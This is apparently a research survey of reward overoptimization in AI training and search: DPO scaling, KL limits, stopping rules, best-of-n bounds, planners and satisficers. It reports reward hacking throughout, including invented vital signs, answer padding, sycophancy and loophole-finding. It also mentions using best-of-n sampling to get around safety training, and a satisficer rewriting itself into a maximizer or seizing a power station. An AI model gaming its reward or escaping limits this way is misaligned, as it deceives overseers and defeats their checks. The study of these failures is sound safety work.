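Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that true performance still rises and then falls under direct preference optimization and similar methods, even though these methods have no separate reward model for training to exploit.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports tests of three methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing forum posts. The tests used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate was how often it preferred the model's. For all three methods, the win rate rose as the penalty loosened and then fell. With loose penalties, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training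 data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. In these methods the language model serves as its own reward model, so this result fits the earlier finding that larger reward models are more robust.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of each model's change from its starting point they could explain by the length of its answers alone. Length explained more of the change in smaller models and in models with a tighter KL limit. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features of the data. If so, a strict limit could favour crude shortcuts such as writing longer answers, which need little KL divergence.

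### How the safe distance grows with data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest recent study in this line, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion in 2022, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion.

In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

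σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term is the familiar limit on how far an average can move within K nats. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the average.

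The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes data, while a looser one allows more optimization than the data can support. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the limit by only about 2.3 nats. Doubling the achievable gain would take four times the KL divergence, which would require raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to about a trillion.

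Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons (300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts). The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. It fitted well for every proxy size, with noisy labels, and for both best-of-n and the exact optimal policy under a KL penalty.

The formula is a better guide to how a limit should change with more data than to what the limit should be. Its value depends on p, a simplified measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats if p is 1 but 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. The theory also gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict when true reward will fall. It assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so it leaves out any general feature, such as length, that a proxy might consistently overrate.

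### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues explained geometrically why true reward starts to fall during optimization in a Markov decision process, and used the explanation to derive a rule for stopping before it does.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. The points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each corner represents a policy that never chooses at random. A policy's total reward is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore defines a direction in this space, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the shape.

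Training typically begins inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it follows that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, true reward starts to fall. At every later face the path turns further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and a decline in true reward becomes more likely.

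Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. When the path is at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. True reward is certain to rise while that sum is below 90°, which is equivalent to

cos φ > sin θ.

Designers can measure cos φ without knowing the true reward. It is the rate at which the proxy is rising per unit of distance, as a fraction of the highest possible rate. The rule is to stop training as soon as cos φ falls below sin θ. If θ is 10°, training can continue until the proxy is rising at 17% of the highest possible rate, but if θ is 45°, it must stop at 71%.

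For example, suppose θ is 30°, so the designers stop when the proxy's rate of increase falls below 50% of its full rate. If the path hits a face that turns it 70° from the proxy, the proxy rises at only 34% of its full rate, and they stop. The true reward's direction could be 100° from the path, in which case continuing would lower the true reward. Stopping rules out that loss, but the direction could also be only 40° from the path, in which case the true reward would have kept rising at 77% of its full rate.

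The researchers tested the rule in simulated grids, trees and randomly connected worlds, some with up to 512 states. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. With the stopping rule, true reward never declined. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, and the loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Without the rule, true reward fell in only 19.3% of experiments, so the rule often stopped training that would have done no harm.

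The designers must know θ in advance. The researchers could calculate it because they had generated both reward functions. Elsewhere, designers might estimate it from the amount of data used to train the proxy, or by evaluating the true reward directly with an expensive method such as expert judgement. They will stop sooner than necessary if their estimate is too high, but if it is too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would with no stopping rule.

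The rule also requires the policy's visit frequencies, which designers can only approximate in large environments. Even the tests in small environments approximated the ideal path, because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Penalizing visits instead of actions

Basing a penalty on visit frequencies can also improve it. An ordinary KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same state, so it may miss changes that build up over time. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a system that delivers insulin to diabetic patients, trained on a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The system learns to give slightly less insulin than the base policy in each dose, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

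They proved that in general almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They propose a chi-squared penalty on visits instead, and estimate the divergence from the output of a second neural network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart.

They compared the penalties in a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, the insulin task and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed and the true aim is short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. This table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better (traffic and insulin are in thousands):

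| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that happened without one. But the KL penalty on actions did little more than preserve the base policy's performance in the pandemic and insulin tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalty on visits achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11%.

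A chatbot that gives a single reply has no later states to visit, so for that task the researchers could only compare chi-squared with KL divergence. The chatbot scored 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties' scores is smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

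These results all use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward among those tried. A designer who can't measure true reward can't choose the strength this way. The chi-squared penalty on visits performed well over a wider range of strengths, though, so choosing the wrong strength does less harm.

### Newer limits against plain KL

*GARDO*, a method for training image generators, applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the proxy ranks much higher than two other scoring models do. It also resets the reference model periodically and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest.

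In one test, the proxy checked whether images followed instructions about the number, colour and position of objects. After 2,000 training steps, a separate model of human preferences scored the images for quality:

| Training | Proxy score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Plain KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

*GARDO* reached the same proxy score as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. But a plain KL penalty produced better images on four of the five quality measures. Two of the five come from the scoring models GARDO uses to decide which images to penalize, so they aren't fully independent tests of it.

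In a second test, the proxy checked whether text in the image was legible. GARDO's proxy score rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, but the preference score fell from 9.75 to 9.51. The score for following instructions about objects fell from 0.65 to 0.60, below the untrained model's 0.63. This decline was slower than without a penalty.

GARDO's advantage over plain KL was clearer on a skill that the original model lacked. The researchers trained models to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO, but only 9% with a strong KL penalty, which had mostly blocked a real improvement.

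Gradient regularization, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, doesn't limit distance at all. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, where a small change such as different formatting greatly changes the score. Their method penalizes the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the model towards regions where the proxy changes more gradually. They compared it with no limit and with a KL penalty, and searched for the best strength of each:

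| Task and model size | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths with AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths with exact checker, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths with exact checker, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

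The first row shows how often another AI model preferred the answers over reference answers, and the other rows show accuracy. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row. The KL penalty helped when an AI judge gave the reward, because that judge was easy to fool. One model trained without a limit learned to add needless brackets and HTML tags to its answers. When an exact checker gave the reward, there was little to exploit, and the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy.

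These models are small, and the theory behind the method applies to continuous actions, while text is discrete. The method would fail if the proxy were wrong over a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues say it could even cause reward hacking in that case, though they didn't see this happen.

Other limits have mostly delayed reward hacking. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict training updates to directions typical of a run without reward hacking, which delays the use of shortcuts in maths problems. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in simulations of legal and institutional rules, and found that restraints on training slowed its discovery of loopholes but did not prevent it.

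### Repairing the proxy before optimizing it

Envelope sampling, from Dandapanthula and colleagues, often helps with the same problem without capping optimization. It selects outputs for experts to label, so that developers can correct the proxy before training on it. Labelling the base model's ordinary outputs seldom reveals errors that affect only rare outputs, so the method starts from the model that training on the flawed proxy would produce, gives extra weight to that model's less likely outputs, and samples from the result.

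The researchers tried this on a 4-billion-parameter model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs such as blood pressure, so a model could raise its score by inventing them. A stronger AI model stood in for physicians and scored eight notes, and another AI model used those scores to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writing model on the revised judge:

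| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, although the notes were hardly better than before training. In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer. The model agreed with the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing it against a judge that rewarded agreement would raise this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% after 256 labels from envelope sampling.

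The study compares two ways of choosing labels, and both groups used training with a built-in KL penalty. It shows that a KL penalty of ordinary strength can leave a serious exploit in place, but not whether envelope sampling beats a stricter penalty.

### Can the proxy show when to stop?

A developer could stop training when the proxy score levels off. *Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a small mathematical example of when this works. The proxy score is 1 − e^(−θ), where θ measures how far training has gone, and the true value is the proxy score minus cθ. The constant c sets how quickly hidden damage builds up.

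With c = 0.15, true value peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. A developer with noisy measurements of true value would stop at step 9 on average and get 0.560. One who watched only the proxy would stop when it levels off, at step 19, and get 0.547. In this case, stopping based on the proxy is nearly as good as stopping based on true value, and much better than continuing to step 60.

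But the developer would see the same proxy curve whatever the value of c. With c = 0.45, true value peaks at step 2, and stopping at step 19 would leave it at roughly −0.2, below its starting value of 0.

Real training runs show the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical questions, with an AI verifier checking each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, the benchmark score was still rising at the last checkpoint. Stopping at step 200 would have been right for the first run but too early for the second, and it took the separate benchmark to reveal this difference.

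*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tracks the divergence between proxy and true reward step by step, using tasks where a program can check every answer exactly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately weakened checkers while the exact checker scored each answer in the background. One weakened checker led the model to pad its answers. In every replication, true reward ended lower than in a control run trained on the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most. Few tasks outside mathematics and code have an exact checker that could reveal this divergence.

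Other signals from training are no better established. Rafailov and colleagues found that for DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices were both poor indicators of the quality of its summaries. The size of the training gradient is more promising. Ackermann and colleagues saw it rise as their models began to fool the AI judge, but it would not reveal an exploit in a flat region of the proxy.

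Developers can also extend the safe range by collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model. If they do this k times, each round needs to cover only 1/k of the total distance d. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds βd ln k to the final gold reward, which moves the peak k times as far out. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and didn't test the prediction.

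An independent measure stays useful only if developers don't train on it heavily. In the chatbot task, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the "true" reward model because it could also be hacked with enough optimization. Using such a measure only to choose a stopping point optimizes against it far less. For example, choosing the best of 20 checkpoints instead of a random one applies at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, of selection.

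## Does sampling and searching at the time of use bring the problem back?

Developers can limit optimization during training and then use the model inside a strong search. The system might sample a thousand answers and return the one the proxy scores highest, or compare hundreds of plans before every action. This search doesn't change the model's weights, so a KL penalty or early stopping in training doesn't restrict it. The search also optimizes for the proxy, and true value can peak and then decline as the search gets stronger, as it did in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves.

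### Two bounds on best-of-n

As noted earlier, best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for 100 draws, and a density ratio of at most n. The density ratio bound holds because the system can only return an output it has drawn, and the chance of drawing an output of probability p at least once in n tries is at most np. Best-of-100 therefore returns a one-in-a-million output at most about once in ten thousand uses.

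A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, but it makes every output it keeps n times as likely. Best-of-n comes close to the cap only for the highest-scoring outputs. With 100 draws, an output at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely. But best-of-n is no safer than the quantilizer if the dangerous outputs are the very highest-scoring ones.

The cap loosens as n, the number of draws, grows. If the highest-scoring output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each draw, the system returns it about 1% of the time with 10,000 draws and about 63% of the time with a million.

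*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* also bounds the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, at (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Combining this with the earlier formulas limits how far selection can raise the proxy's average error, measured here in standard deviations of the error under the model:

| Draws | KL divergence (at most) | Rise in error, tails no heavier than normal | Rise in error, any tails with a finite standard deviation |
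|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 71 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 draws adds little to the worst case if we assume the errors are well-behaved, but makes it ten times as bad without that assumption.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can never move more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, away from the model, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very unlikely, as long texts usually are. When it is wrong, it overstates the distance, so a developer who relies on it will stop increasing n too soon.

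### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how true value changes as the number of draws increases. According to their main theorem, it either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four possible shapes:

- True value rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
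- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls throughout.

How true value changes with the number of draws depends on the average true value at each percentile of the proxy score. If this average rises among the lowest-scoring outputs and falls among the highest-scoring ones, true value peaks at a finite number of draws, called the hacking threshold. Any developer who keeps adding draws will then eventually cause hacking. If the average starts falling at a low percentile, the best number of draws may be one, which means no selection.

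Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its proxy score is in the top 10% but not the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%, and is worth 0 otherwise. Average true value is then 0.09 with one draw, 0.70 with 30, 0.10 with 1,000 and nearly 1 with 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if true value changes direction at most once as proxy percentile increases. Developers can't assume this about a proxy if they have never checked the outputs it scores highest.

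A simple case shows what determines the threshold. Suppose an output's true value equals its percentile rank, from 0 to 1, except that a top fraction ε is worthless. With n draws, the average true value is

[n/(n + 1)] × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹,

which peaks where n(n + 1) is about 1/ε. If the top 5% is worthless, the best number of draws is four. True value is then 0.62, and it falls to 0.39 with 16 draws and below 0.01 with 100. If only one output in 10,000 is worthless, the best number is about 100.

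Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the threshold in practice. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and independent scores, perhaps from a more expensive judge. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to percentiles, calculates how true value would change with n, and finds the point where the change reaches zero. Developers do this once and use the result for every later query. But the method can miss rare errors. If one output in 10,000 is overrated, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no overrated outputs, and the calculation would then recommend far too many draws.

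The same algorithm can tune two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 it ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws one output plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When proxy scores are evenly spread, it comes within 0.007 nats of the best policy under a KL penalty, so developers can imitate penalties of different strengths without retraining the model.

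Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy that was exact except among its top-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower true reward. When the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more draws. Their second test used trained reward models and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ or n again kept true reward at its peak. Where a reward model conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0.

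### Separating computation from optimization strength

In best-of-n, the number of draws does two jobs. More draws make it likelier that a good answer is available, and they also strengthen the selection for errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how the two effects trade off. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary outputs, and let C be the average density ratio of some better policy that the system tries to match. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most

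C/n + ε√n.

The term C/n is the risk of never drawing a good answer. The term ε√n follows from the cap, because if no output becomes more than n times as likely, the average squared error can grow at most n-fold. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the total reaches its minimum of 0.19 at around 160 draws. At 10,000 draws the error term alone is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows at this rate.

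Their alternative uses the draws to imitate a chi-squared penalty of fixed strength β:

1. Draw n outputs and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the average of max(0, (score − cutoff)/β) equals 1. This quantity is each output's weight, the factor by which its probability should rise.
3. Go through a set of draws one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
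4. If none is accepted, return one extra draw without looking at its score.

Suppose scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, and the highest-scoring output becomes ten times as likely as before. This holds whether the system draws a hundred outputs or a million, because extra draws only make the imitation more exact. With a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most about ε√C, or 0.03 in the example above, compared with 0.19 for best-of-n at its best.

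Huang and colleagues tested both methods on a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, using three sets of questions and four reward models, with up to 8,192 draws. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the chi-squared rule raised it by 0.9%. The chi-squared rule did better in eight of the twelve combinations, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favoured the chi-squared rule, because the researchers reported its results at the best β.

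### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the chi-squared rule too conservative because it holds back every unusual answer equally, including good ones. They leave the selection rule unchanged and lower the proxy scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar.

Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from each score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. The table shows accuracy for a language model with 3 billion parameters, at the best number of draws and at 512:

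| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, the reward model did more harm than good, and the penalty only partly offset this. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best on those sets.

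Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer also lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The penalty can't catch a shortcut that is common in ordinary answers, because those look familiar. It also leaves the cap of best-of-n unchanged, so a large enough search could find bad answers that the reward model scores highly and the penalty misses.

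### Planners that exploit a learned reward

A planner searches again before every action, so it has many chances to find an error. Bakshi and Bose measured the effect in simulated robots. Their controller starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, and at each moment it does the following:

1. It takes the policy's plan for the next 20 steps and makes 256 noisy variants.
2. It predicts the result of each variant and scores it with a reward model learned from people's comparisons.
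3. It weights each plan by exp(score/temperature).
4. It carries out the first action of the weighted average, and then starts again.

Lowering the temperature makes the controller search harder, and at the limit it picks the best of 256 plans. The predictions came from the exact simulator, so they added no errors.

In one task, the robot had to open a drawer. The table shows its average true return and how often it succeeded, with reward models trained on 500 comparisons from a simulated labeller or 300 from one of the authors:

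| Controller | Simulated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 898 (100%) | 898 (100%) |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 (100%) | 1,090 (100%) |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 707 (90%) | 851 (100%) |
| Hard search, learned reward | 504 (55%) | 216 (0%) |

Of the reward models Bakshi and Bose trained, the one trained on human labels was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, at 97%. Yet under hard search, the robot pulled about 10 cm short of the handle and never opened the drawer. Bakshi and Bose trace the problem largely to 55 pairs of clips that the human labeller could not tell apart. The planner compares many similar plans, so it depends on the reward model getting such close comparisons right. Another reward model was 88% accurate on held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the plans' true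 returns.

Search didn't always do harm. On a window-opening task, it raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 simulated labels instead of 500, hard search also became safe on the drawer task, but not on a plate-sliding task.

Bakshi and Bose turned their chi-squared bound into a rule for how hard to search. For a planner, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least the gain in score minus σs, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the candidate plans and s is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. The guarantee is best with weights that rise in a straight line above a cutoff, at the temperature where

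temperature × s = σ.

If σ is as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the planner should not search at all.

Suppose the scores of 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The best plan typically scores about 2.8 above average, but picking it alone makes s about 16, so the planner could lose as much as 5.2. Spreading the weight equally over the top quarter raises the score by 1.27 with an s of 1.73, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4. Adding more plans makes the guarantee for the single best one worse, because its score grows much more slowly than s.

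To estimate σ, the method has a judge rank 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans and checks how often the reward model agrees. When the rankings were based on true return, the robot opened the drawer in all 50 runs with each reward model, with an average return of 840 for one model and 852 for the other. This prevented the collapse, but the robot still did slightly worse than with imitation alone. With the human-labelled reward model, the robot never searched under this rule.

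The result depended on who ranked the 100 pairs. When the author who had labelled the training data also ranked the pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the reward model and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other author ranked them. Better labels helped more than a better limit. When half of the 500 simulated labels came from the planner's own behaviour, and the planner penalized plans that five reward models scored differently, its return was 975, higher than imitation's.

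### Siren worlds

An early argument for bounded search uses a thought experiment in which people search every possible future and choose the one that looks best on inspection. Some futures, called siren worlds, would look irresistible while hiding enormous suffering. In others, called marketing worlds, so much would go into impressing the inspector that little would be left for making the world good. A complete search would find both kinds even if nobody designed them, because they are possible. A more thorough inspection would change which futures rank highest, but people would still choose the one that best passes the inspection.

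A smaller search can find a good future without finding a siren world if siren worlds are much rarer than good futures. Suppose one random future in a trillion is good and one in a quadrillion is a siren world. A search of a thousand futures will almost certainly find neither. A search of a trillion has a 63% chance of including a good future and a 0.1% chance of including a siren world. A search of a quadrillion will almost certainly include good futures, but it also has a 63% chance of including a siren world, which it would then select.

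Drawing from a better set of options reduces the search needed. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions that people consider important lead to only about 33 million futures, and these are far more likely to include a good one than 33 million random futures are. The safeguard fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that itself optimizes for passing the inspection, because that AI would carry out a much larger search than the one over decisions.

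### Limiting the whole system

Limits on training and limits on search can each look safe alone but be dangerous in combination. In the share-trading example, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 produced a model that crashes the market 2.2% of the time and is only 0.19 nats from its base distribution. Best-of-100 sampling from the base distribution would crash the market 0.01% of the time. Best-of-100 sampling from the trained model crashes it 89% of the time and produces a policy about 12 nats from the base distribution.

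Caps on the density ratio are easier to combine, because they multiply. If training makes no output more than 10 times as likely and the system then takes the best of 100 draws, no output becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was before training. Developers could therefore set one cap for the whole system and divide it between training and search. A system that selects at every step of a long task uses up such a cap quickly, as a quantilizer does.

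Wahi points out that a system can adapt to its evaluator while its weights stay fixed, for example through a revised prompt or a shared memory that carries an exploit into later tasks. Limiting the number of words edited doesn't control this adaptation, because one added line can change behaviour more than a long addition.

Developers also don't control every search that people run on their models. As Beirami and colleagues note, other researchers have used best-of-n to get around models' safety training, by sampling until a forbidden answer appears. Limiting the number of samples in a developer's own product doesn't limit how many a determined user can take, or restrict any planning that the model has learned to do internally.

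## Do agents that aim for "good enough" stay moderate?

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for aiming for an acceptable level, or aspiration level, instead of the best possible result. Satisficing limits the result an agent aims for, rather than how long the agent searches or how far it moves from a base distribution.

### Three designs with one name

People use the word "satisficer" for at least three different designs:

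- A capped maximizer gains no more utility once it has enough of something, but it still takes the action with the highest expected utility.
- A threshold agent accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. This is the usual meaning of "satisficer", and the one used below.
- A band agent accepts an action only if the expected result lies between a lower and an upper limit.

Suppose the designers want about nine paperclips. The cap is 9, the threshold is 8.5, and the band runs from 8.5 to 9.5. The three designs treat these four plans very differently:

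| Plan | Average paperclips | Average with the cap | Satisficer | Band agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make nine, with a 99% chance of success | 8.91 | 8.91 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Seize a power station first, for a 99.99% chance | 8.999 | 8.999 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Build a factory with a 99% chance of making a million | 990,000 | 8.91 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Take a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips | 10 | Almost 0 | Accepts | Rejects |

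The capped maximizer seizes the power station to gain a little more certainty, as in the pink-car example. A system that has painted its one car can always do more to stop someone repainting it, or to check that it is pink. Penalizing effort would make the system stop once the penalty outweighed the value of extra certainty. But the measure of effort would also have to include harm to other people, making it another proxy that could be wrong.

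The satisficer accepts all four plans. It has no preference for the dangerous ones, but its rule doesn't exclude them either.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold:

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one.
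2. Expected utility is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge, unless other agents punish maximizers.
3. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, handing the task to a maximizer will reach it too.
4. The plan may be complicated, while becoming a maximizer may be simple for an agent that can modify itself.

The satisficer could also leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximizer. One commenter noted that this maximizer might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had met its goal.

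Another commenter described a game show in which a satisficer has to change to reach its target of nine paperclips. The show starts with a coin toss. If the agent loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down it gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

A maximizer would hold out for the 10, so it expects

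½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the maximizer reaches the target, so the satisficer rewrites itself.

The example depends on a target that equals the best result anyone could expect. With a target of 8.5, the agent could stay as it was. Even with the original target, it doesn't have to become a maximizer in general, since firmly resolving to refuse the first prize would be enough. The pressure to maximize therefore comes from setting the target close to the limit of what is possible, and designers may not know where that limit is. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports a related problem in a simple learning rule, which never stops exploring if its aspiration level is too high.

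An agent that chose a complete strategy before the toss wouldn't need to rewrite itself, because it would plan from the start to refuse the 9. Armstrong accepted this and concluded that such an agent would often already behave like a maximizer. A commenter replied that the agent would still differ from a maximizer whenever several strategies met the threshold, because it wouldn't have to pick the best one.

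### Indifference is not attraction

Part of the dispute was about definitions. One commenter proposed an agent whose utility is 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a paperclip maximizer would overshoot the range. Armstrong replied that the agent was already a maximizer, though of a bounded utility, and that the two sides agreed about how each design would behave.

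A satisficer above its threshold has no reason to change, so the word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong. The argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer. But if the agent is indifferent, its choice will depend on something else, such as which acceptable plan its search finds first. If becoming a maximizer is simple, the search may find that plan early.

Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold in future doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its expected utility.

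A satisficer may have practical reasons to stay moderate. Trying to take over the world would provoke opposition, so making a small request that people are likely to grant could be a safer way to get nine paperclips. These reasons offer less protection against an agent strong enough to defeat the opposition.

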